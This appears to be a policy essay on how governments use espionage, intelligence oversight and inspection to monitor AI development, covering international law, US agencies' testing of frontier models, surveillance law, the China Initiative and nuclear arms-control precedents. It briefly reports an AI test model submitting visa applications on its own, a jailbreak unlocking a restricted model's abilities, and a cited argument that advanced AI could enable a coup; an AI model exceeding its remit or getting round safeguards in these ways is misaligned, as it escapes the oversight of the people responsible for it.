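Article 2(4) prohibits the threat of force as well as its use. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. It did not accept that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat, so a state may presumably keep missiles that could reach a rival's data centres. But if bombing a laboratory for crossing a red line would be illegal, so is publishing an escalation ladder that ends in such a strike. A threat to corrupt a training run would not break Article 2(4), although it could be unlawful intervention.

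Governments seldom face consequences for such threats. American presidents said for years that all options were "on the table" against Iran. But the illegality of a threat could matter later, because a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the Charter. This is a problem for the plan to use fear of attack to get rivals to accept inspection. A government that let inspectors in because its rival had threatened to bomb its data centres could later claim that the agreement had never bound it. Iraq could not make this argument about the 1991 inspections, because the Security Council had imposed them, but the Council can't impose inspections on a country with a veto.

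| Act | Main rule | What lawyers dispute | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a laboratory's files remotely | No general ban on espionage | Whether intrusion alone violates sovereignty | Not unlawful internationally, but a crime locally |
| Hacking a laboratory to help a domestic company | US-China promise of 2015 | What the thief intended | Breaks a political promise, but probably no binding rule |
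| Corrupting a training run | Sovereignty and non-intervention | Whether physical damage is necessary | Probably unlawful, but short of force |
| Destroying chips with malware | Article 2(4) | Whether it is also an armed attack | Unlawful force, except in self-defence |
| Bombing a data centre in peacetime | Articles 2(4) and 51 | How close an attack must be | Unlawful on almost any current reading |
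| Bombing a data centre in wartime | Military objectives and proportionality | Whether civilian servers in the building count | Depends on military use and expected civilian harm |
| Announcing that a red line will bring a strike | Article 2(4) | How explicit a threat must be | Unlawful if the strike would be |

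## Intelligence agencies as overseers of AI companies at home

A government that spies on foreign AI projects also wants to know what AI companies at home are doing. It can ask these companies to cooperate, pay them to, or sometimes order them to, and the officials with the most reason to ask often work for intelligence agencies.

### Why the agencies come home

Counter-espionage is one reason for intelligence agencies to oversee AI companies at home. If an American agency learns that a foreign service has recruited an engineer in San Francisco, that information is useless until somebody tells the engineer's employer. The agency also has to know which of the company's systems matter most, or it may not recognise a threat to them.

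Agencies also need to know about domestic AI projects to judge foreign ones. If spies obtained a new training method from a laboratory in Hangzhou, an analyst couldn't tell whether it put China ahead without knowing whether American laboratories had already tried it. Pruet and colleagues think security planning now depends on information from AI laboratories, as nuclear deterrence once depended on advice from nuclear scientists. They wrote for OpenAI, which would gain influence from such an arrangement, but they are right that measuring a lead requires information about both sides. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, Washington would also have to check its own laboratories before it could assure Beijing that they were below the red line.

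Intelligence agencies' best claim to overseeing AI companies is that some tests require secret knowledge. A civilian tester can ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon but may be unable to judge the answer, because the correct one is classified. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads. The agency drew up a list of signs that a question is dangerous, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's engineers to read it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a filter based on the list had caught about 95 per cent of dangerous questions in a preliminary test, without flagging any harmless ones. The test used artificial questions, so the filter may do worse with real users.

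This claim is weaker for hacking, since private security firms know a lot about it. It is weakest for research automation, which no intelligence agency is likely to understand better than the AI labs do.

### Who does what in Washington

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the US intelligence agencies and advises the president but has no authority over private companies. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, is a corporate lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. He has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

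On 4 October President Trump named Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force is a committee of people who already had government jobs, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) observed that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

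The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center, founded in 2023, advises on protecting AI systems that matter to national security. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA's director a task closer to regulation. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the director uses a classified test of AI systems' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

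Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, although Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. An earlier draft set the review period at 90 days. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, welcomes the cut because laboratories can now comply without delaying a release. The shorter period makes the review easy to accept but leaves little time to respond if testers find something serious.

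The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by criticising "overly burdensome regulation", and a later clause rules out compulsory licensing. The order's 30 days come before a model reaches outside partners, so a laboratory could use the model for its own research for months beforehand. A system that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review. An intelligence recursion could therefore begin without the government having tested the model behind it.

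The civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It also set up TRAINS, a group in which the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, test models for national-security risks. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the centre and assigned it unclassified evaluations, leaving classified work to its partners.

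Civilians led TRAINS, and the NSA was a member. Under the June order, the NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency design the review, and NIST is only consulted.

| Body | Legal basis | What it can require of an AI company | Money and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence reform law of 2004 | Nothing directly | Publishes a total for national intelligence; informs two congressional committees |
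| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement and a charter | Nothing by itself | No budget in the announcement; reports to the president and his chief of staff |
| NSA | Presidential directives and defence laws | Security rules for some government work | Secret budget; informs the intelligence committees |
| CAISI | Commerce Department's general powers over standards | Nothing, since its agreements are voluntary | Public funding, up to $10 million in 2024; ordinary congressional oversight |
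| Commerce Department's export office | Export control law of 2018 | A licence before foreigners get controlled technology | Public budget; ordinary congressional oversight |
| FTC and Justice Department | Consumer-protection, civil and criminal law | Documents and testimony, with penalties through the courts | Public budgets; ordinary congressional oversight |

### What the force has done

The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders warning all AI companies that "delayed notification" and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The force can't punish a late report itself. According to CNA's *US's AI task force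 sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton told CNBC that any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department.

At the meeting, Michael took on designing a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Kupor took critical infrastructure, and Ferguson law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are responsible for the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. The force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules. This fits the charter, which calls for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence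 Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

In November the Justice Department announced an AI task force of its own, which includes the FBI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they bring charges in cases involving AI. Such notice could stop two offices from treating the same company inconsistently. It could also let political appointees intervene in a case against a company they like or dislike.

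The most concrete result came on 3 December, when officials met six companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance. The force has therefore mostly set deadlines for commitments the companies had already made.

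### Britain and China

Britain gives civilians the leading role in overseeing AI companies. The AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry and has about £66 million a year. It tests models by agreement with the companies, and no statute lets it demand a model. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, operates under a 1994 act and includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies on defending their networks. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the task force from which the institute grew, so the agency could give advice but did not have the final decision. An ordinary parliamentary committee can question the institute in public. GCHQ answers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which works mostly in secret and complained in 2025 that it was badly short of staff.

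China gives its intelligence services much more legal authority. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and lets the authorities detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing it. The law covers the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign espionage and domestic counter-espionage. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to assist extends, since the law also requires officers to respect people's rights. But if the ministry told a laboratory to hand over an unreleased model, the laboratory would have little hope of resisting in court.

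The Cyberspace Administration of China, not the ministry, is the country's ordinary AI regulator. It reviews public chatbots before launch, checking among other things for forbidden political content. There is no well-documented case of the ministry changing a model's release, though a Chinese company would have good reason not to publicise one.

### How advice becomes pressure

Most American intelligence agencies can influence AI companies but have no authority over them. Some of this influence comes from security clearances. An executive without one can't read a classified warning, and American courts have been very reluctant to review clearance denials since a Supreme Court decision in 1988. Agencies also have influence through threat briefings. An agency might tell a company that a supplier works for a foreign service, but withhold the evidence to protect a source. The company would probably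 drop the supplier, because keeping it would look reckless if the warning proved true.

Pre-release testing can lead a company to change its product without any threat. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had no power to require the fix, but OpenAI had its own interest in making it.

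Procurement gives the government more leverage. In 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It then fell out with Anthropic over limits the company wanted on the use of its models. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from all military work.

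The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued. A defence ministry can reasonably refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but this label also affected what other companies could buy. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, kept working with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was a danger to national security.

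In June 2026 the government used binding authority to halt a release. Amazon had found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that it said unlocked the abilities of the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

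Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos first. The department lifted the ban on 30 June, after less than three weeks. Its letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on "releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". The ban gave the government a continuing role in the company's releases.

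That month the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). The White House had only made a request, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor's models go offline and might not have felt free to refuse.

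Press accounts attribute these decisions to the Commerce Department, the White House and the defence secretary. An intelligence agency may have advised any of them, but the public record does not show whether one did or whether its advice affected the decisions.

### Expertise and conflicting interests

Intelligence agencies can combine a test result with information that nobody else has. If the NSA knows that foreign hackers are already trying a certain technique, it can treat a model that performs it well as an urgent problem. Agencies can also work with the executive branch much faster than Congress can pass a law. But this speed has drawbacks. Commerce acted against Fable over a jailbreak whose seriousness was disputed, and withdrew the order within weeks.

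The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both breaks into foreign computers and protects American ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws helps with both jobs, and the agency now decides whether such a model deserves special review. It might want to use the model before others can repair the flaws. It might also support a wide release to defenders, since the June order asks the government to help coordinate repairs. Nobody has shown that the NSA has abused its position in AI testing.

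The NSA's record is mixed. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and told Microsoft only after the agency's hacking tools had leaked. In May 2017 attackers used one of those tools, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. American and British officials blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many computers still lacked it. In 2014 NIST withdrew a method of generating random numbers for encryption after reports that the NSA had designed it with a secret weakness. This matters for CAISI, which is part of NIST and depends on its reputation for independence.

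China has built a similar conflict into law. Since 2021 it has required software makers there to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A 2023 Atlantic Council study found that the system shares these reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security.

Secrecy makes these conflicts hard to check. The White House finalised the framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the test questions were public, developers could train their models to pass and hackers might learn from them, but these reasons for secrecy do not apply to the rules for running the review. In a response to the June order, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence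 over "institutional faith".

A simple calculation shows why outsiders need the evidence. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and honest officials restrict 80 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. The chance that a restricted model is dangerous is

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.64

Suppose the president dislikes one company, and officials block a fifth of the models from it that they would otherwise have allowed. They would then restrict 84 per cent of the company's dangerous models and 24 per cent of its safe ones. The chance that a restricted model from this company is dangerous falls to 28 per cent. If the test results are secret, the public can't tell which restrictions were based on them and may start to ignore all restrictions.

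This worry is plausible. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that government involvement in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The force answers directly to the White House. The FTC, which Clayton named as an enforcer, also has fewer people inclined to disagree with the president since Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members in March 2025. A different party could misuse the same arrangement after an election.

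Congress is poorly placed to monitor how intelligence agencies oversee AI companies. The law requires the agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but it is unclear whether chairing an AI policy committee counts as an intelligence activity. Other committees can question the Commerce Department in public, but their members may be unable to discuss the classified tests behind its decisions.

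### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Under the accord, companies would hire outside auditors, which is a more open form of oversight. An auditor could publish its method and explain a failed test to customers, competitors and legislators. But the auditor depends on fees from the company it audits. Financial auditors had the same problem, and in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises that board, so Clayton should know the problem well. The companies' promises to the force would be more convincing if someone independent also checked the auditors.

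In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI laboratories, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. American bank regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks, where they can follow up an odd figure before the next annual report. An evaluator with similar access could see how a laboratory uses a model before releasing it, which the 30-day review can easily miss.

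Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators would depend on the company's continued consent. The company could restrict their access just when they found something embarrassing. They could also become too friendly with the people they see every day. Publishing the terms of access and any later changes would make it easier to notice when a company reduced access, but a law protecting that access would be better.

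Outside evaluators lack the classified knowledge needed to judge a model's answer about warhead design. Nuclear and intelligence specialists should run the few tests that require such knowledge and give their findings to a civilian body, which would decide what to do and publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can. Outside evaluators could run the other tests, including those for research automation. This would be slower than leaving everything to the NSA, and the civilian body would need enough cleared staff to challenge the specialists.

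Foreign governments would find an evaluator's published report more useful than a verdict from the NSA. Chinese officials would still have reason to distrust an evaluator that an American company had chosen, but they could at least examine its methods. They would have much less reason to believe an agency that spies on them. NSA staff working inside a laboratory might also make the laboratory look like a military project, and Washington would find it harder to claim that it was just a private business.

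## What surveillance of AI development costs in civil liberties

Surveillance of AI development most obviously affects researchers, especially foreign-born ones, and employees who might leak. Agencies may also take an interest in cloud computing customers and in users whose conversations pass through a laboratory's systems. Foreigners abroad have the least protection, because the US Constitution generally does not shield them from American searches and few have anywhere to complain.

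### American surveillance powers

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, found that the executive branch had spied on Americans for their political views. The act's original procedure requires a court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), agents who want to read the messages of a researcher in California must show a secret court probable cause to believe that he is an agent of a foreign power. Being born in China is not sufficient evidence. The order can require a company or landlord to help, so it could apply to both a laboratory and a data centre. The company can object in the secret court. The researcher normally learns of the surveillance only if prosecutors use the results against him,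 and even then his lawyers almost never see the application for the order.

Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, allows surveillance without individual court orders. The court approves a set of rules for a year, and the agencies then choose their own targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States. Michigan Public (2026) puts the number of people affected at hundreds of thousands a year. If the NSA targets an engineer in Hangzhou who uses an American email service, for example, no judge reviews that choice. If she writes to a former classmate at a Californian laboratory, the agency also gets his replies, and the FBI can later search for his name without a warrant if a supervisor or lawyer approves. If the classmate is in California on a work visa, the agency can target him directly whenever he flies home.

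Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the FISA court approved the latest rules in March and they remain valid for a year. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wants a prompt renewal, in case companies start refusing to comply. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not restored the law by early December.

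Companies that refused a demand for data now would probably lose in court. Yahoo refused one during a similar gap in 2008, and the court held that the demand was still valid, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. An AI company almost certainly counts as a provider that the government can compel, because the definition includes firms that offer the public computer storage or processing. Courts have applied that definition to any company that gives its staff email, according to testimony from the law firm Alston & Bird.

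A data centre that only houses other firms' equipment is a harder case. According to the law firm ZwillGen, earlier rulings seem to have excluded companies that only had access to equipment. In 2024 Congress extended the definition to nearly any service provider with such access, apart from places like homes and restaurants. The Senate intelligence committee wrote in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) that it meant to cover only the type of company in one court case, reportedly a cloud data centre, and that the number of such companies was "extremely small". But the list is classified, and a committee's statement of intent does not change the words of the law. The Brennan Center also warns that a firm unable to isolate one person's messages would have to give the NSA access to the equipment itself.

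Agencies can't use Section 702 to target an American laboratory or anyone inside the United States. They rely on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, for most spying abroad. The order would normally cover an operation to break into a laboratory's network in Hangzhou. No judge approves such an operation, and the people affected have almost no way to challenge it. The order does not let agencies compel an American company to help, but it could become more important if Section 702 ends. In June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

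The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand basic customer records from a communications provider without a judge's approval. From a cloud company, it could get a customer's name, address and length of service, but not the content of messages. The FBI often forbids the company to tell the customer about the letter, so only the company can challenge it in court. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had issued some letters improperly and had underreported to Congress how many it issued.

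Agencies can sometimes avoid these procedures by buying data. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains that the government can legally buy personal information from brokers without a warrant. Location records, for example, might show which laboratory employees regularly meet a foreign diplomat. A bill in the U.S. Congress would extend Section 702 for four years but repeal the wider definition of a provider and stop federal law enforcement from buying such data.

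| Person watched | What others could collect | Main authority | Chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born researcher in the US | Messages and foreign contacts | Individual FISA order | In court, if prosecuted |
| Employee suspected of leaking | Work accounts, devices and phone records | Employer's rules; a subpoena or warrant | Employment law, or in court |
| Cloud customer | Identity, payments and computing use | Provider's contract; national security letter for basic records | Little, unless told |
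| User of an AI model | Conversations and uploaded files | Warrant; Section 702 for foreigners abroad | In court, if prosecuted |
| Foreigner abroad | Nearly anything an agency can reach | Section 702 or Executive Order 12333 | Usually none |

Companies already collect much of this data for reasons unrelated to espionage. Laboratories scan conversations for misuse, and in 2025 OpenAI said it might refer users who threatened serious harm to others to the police. Cloud companies know who pays to use their chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making them verify foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained certain large models, but it had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office. Such a rule could help detect a secret training run abroad, but it would also collect details about many innocent customers.

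### China and the European Union

Companies in China must assist the intelligence services. Users can assert privacy rights against a company, but when secrecy requires it, the law lets state bodies collect personal data without telling the person. AI researchers also face travel restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

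The European Union leaves national security mostly to its members, so a laboratory in Paris faces French surveillance law and one in Berlin faces German law. European courts have still set limits on surveillance. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. American courts have not extended that protection to foreigners abroad, such as an engineer in Hangzhou. Europeans, unlike Chinese citizens, can also complain to a special American review body if they suspect unlawful surveillance by the United States. It tells them only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which, so they don't learn whether anyone was watching them.

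### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China, and ended it in February 2022. It is probably the best recent evidence of what happens when the American government looks for spies among scientists.

*Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) reports that the department charged 148 individuals. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate is hard to interpret because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, as John C. Yang, who leads an Asian American civil rights group, told a House committee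 (*Testimony of John C. Yang*, 2026). He describes most of the others as paperwork cases, which is an overstatement, since they also included hacking and export violations.

His description fits the academics better. The Wire China reported that prosecutors had indicted some 20 academics in the United States, formally accused only one of stealing secrets, and won four convictions or guilty pleas by then. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, with failing to disclose ties to China when he applied for research money. They dropped the charges in January 2022, a year after his arrest.

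Prosecutors were already charging more people of Chinese descent before the initiative began. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, classified Economic Espionage Act defendants by name and found that the Chinese share rose from 17 per cent in 1997–2009 to 52 per cent afterwards. More theft for China's benefit could explain part of that increase. SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a summary of Stanford research, reports that defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average but were more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed. Prejudice is harder to rule out as an explanation for that pattern. When the department ended the initiative, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

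Fear spread well beyond the people charged. Yang says University of Cincinnati faculty reported that FBI agents had come to their homes and asked them to inform on Chinese colleagues. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. NextShark's *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback* reports that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. The rise began before the initiative, and better jobs in China and the pandemic may also have contributed, so the figures do not show how many people the initiative drove away.

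The threat may still be real. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes a Chinese campaign of hacking, insider theft and misuse of research partnerships, though it accepts that the movement of talent is often beneficial. But spies are rare among the people an investigator might suspect. Suppose ten of 5,000 foreign-born AI researchers work for a foreign service, and investigators correctly suspect eight of them but also suspect 2 per cent of the others. They would suspect about 100 innocent researchers along with the eight spies. If those researchers and their friends left, an American laboratory could lose more than it gained from catching the spies.

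Some members of Congress want to revive the programme. In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with language directing the Justice Department to restore it. Lawmakers removed the language before the final vote in January 2026, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, from Yang's organisation. The government has also turned to visa policy. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields, although President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

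### How inspection compares

| | Espionage | Consensual inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who is observed? | Anyone who might lead to useful information | Mainly staff at agreed sites |
| Do they know? | Rarely | Usually |
| Who sees the data? | The agency and anyone it chooses to tell | Inspectors and the governments in the agreement |
| Can anyone contest an error? | Mostly only if a case reaches court | The operator can explain or ask for another test |
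| Can anyone enforce limits? | Courts and legislators at home, to some extent | The operator can block access, and other parties can complain |

The chance to contest errors matters a great deal to people under suspicion. Linwei Ding could get his espionage convictions overturned because prosecutors had to present their evidence in court. An engineer whose employer quietly drops her after a classified warning may never learn what the warning was, so she cannot rebut it. Even with a court case, recovery can be slow. Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, told investigators in 2013 that she had last seen a former classmate in "2011", when it was 2012. Yang recounts that prosecutors charged Chen with making a false statement, then dropped the case. She fought for years to get her job back, and the government settled with her only in 2022.

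Inspection safeguards protect governments and companies first. An engineer has not consented to an interview just because her employer signed an agreement, and an inspector who reads records of how a model was used may also read its users' conversations. The agreement, or the national law that implements it, has to protect employees and users separately. The American law that implements the treaty banning chemical weapons offers a precedent, since it generally requires officials to get a warrant if a plant refuses to admit the inspectors.

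Inspection can also be more intrusive than espionage if the agreed rule is strict enough. Inspectors who count chips can mostly leave researchers alone. But a ban on AI research would also cover work that needs few chips, and enforcing it could mean questioning researchers and searching their offices. Rotblat's citizen reporting would go further by legally requiring people to inform on colleagues who broke a treaty. A scientist might reasonably prefer to this having foreign satellites photograph a few large data centres.

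If countries rely on espionage to monitor each other's AI development, the main threat to civil liberties at home may come from defending against foreign spies. Spying abroad intrudes very little on a country's own citizens. An American satellite over Inner Mongolia photographs no Americans, though the Chinese workers below have a claim to privacy too. But if both countries spy, Chinese agencies would be trying just as hard to get into American laboratories, and no American court can limit what they collect. The US government would then have a reason to investigate the laboratories' employees. Following Hendrycks and colleagues' advice against hardening AI projects would avoid some of this, but a company that has just found an intruder is unlikely to do so.

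### From secret knowledge to political power

Intelligence agencies could also give a government power over its opponents. The government would need secret knowledge of what AI systems can do, enough leverage to make companies cooperate, and the willingness to use surveillance for political ends. Public evidence exists for each of these separately.

The NSA's classified tests provide some of the knowledge, and the government has already shown its leverage over Anthropic. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to ban the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans, among other limits. The Pentagon said it had no plans for such surveillance and wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Because the government can lawfully buy so much data, allowing any lawful purpose would permit a good deal of surveillance.

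Agencies have also used their powers against people engaged in ordinary politics, as the Church Committee documented in the 1970s. In November 2026 more than two dozen groups wrote to congressional leaders that agencies had misused Section 702 against protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The FBI has blamed many of its improper searches on staff who misunderstood the rules, and Congress tightened those rules in 2024. Nobody has shown that the White House ordered the searches, but officials could also misuse the same database deliberately.

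It is conjecture that a government will combine all three. No public evidence shows an intelligence agency using what it knew about an AI laboratory against a political opponent, or a president forcing a laboratory to help him do so. But a government with a model that could read millions of messages would need far fewer people to watch its citizens. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch some 16 million people, and any of those employees might have refused an order or leaked it. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize power without the cooperation that past coups required. Such a group might learn from secret testing which model to take. With an international inspectorate, more people would have that knowledge, but a government could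 still misuse its own agencies.

Congress has recently shown that it can resist extending surveillance powers. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reports that Democrats turned against renewing Section 702 after President Trump chose Bill Pulte as temporary intelligence director. Pulte had no national-security background and had pursued some of Trump's political opponents over alleged mortgage fraud. On 11 June 2026, the House defeated another attempt to extend the law, 218 to 198, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). Yet the agencies can continue the surveillance until 17 March 2027.

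## Using espionage to support inspection

States have usually been able to use both espionage and inspection. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union first spied on each other, then protected some of that spying by treaty, and later sent inspectors to answer questions that spying had left unanswered.

### Satellites first, then visitors

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed one agreement limiting missile defences and another freezing the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. Moscow would not accept inspectors, so each side relied on its own national technical means, chiefly satellites. Both agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring or deliberately hiding things from it. Neither side had to change its ordinary building practices, so a shipyard could keep building submarines under a roof. The two governments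 also set up a commission where either could ask about something it had seen.

The negotiators mostly limited things that satellites could count, such as silos, submarines and large radars, and set no limit on warheads. This worked fairly well. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty did not allow one. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft and admitted the violation only in 1989.

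The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but satellites could not check everything it covered. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk was still making a permitted missile, the SS-25, which had a stage that looked much like one in the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore watched the factory gate for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty also made satellite monitoring easier by requiring bases for the permitted mobile missiles to open their shelter roofs and bring the missiles outside within six hours of a request.

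Those inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected without inspectors. But Russia denied it, much of the evidence was secret, and NATO's members did not formally endorse the accusation until December 2018. The treaty collapsed the following year.

### New START without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is the best test of whether intelligence can replace on-site inspections, because inspections stopped while its limits were still in force. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and the crew exposed its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads.

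The United States and Russia suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. It also stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States withheld most of its own in response.

In its annual reports to Congress, the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022, or throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have gone slightly over the limit at times in 2024, but had high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above it. The department could not be more precise because satellites cannot see under a missile's nose cone, and Russia's declared total was already close to the limit. Its last declaration, in September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, so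 two more would have broken the limit.

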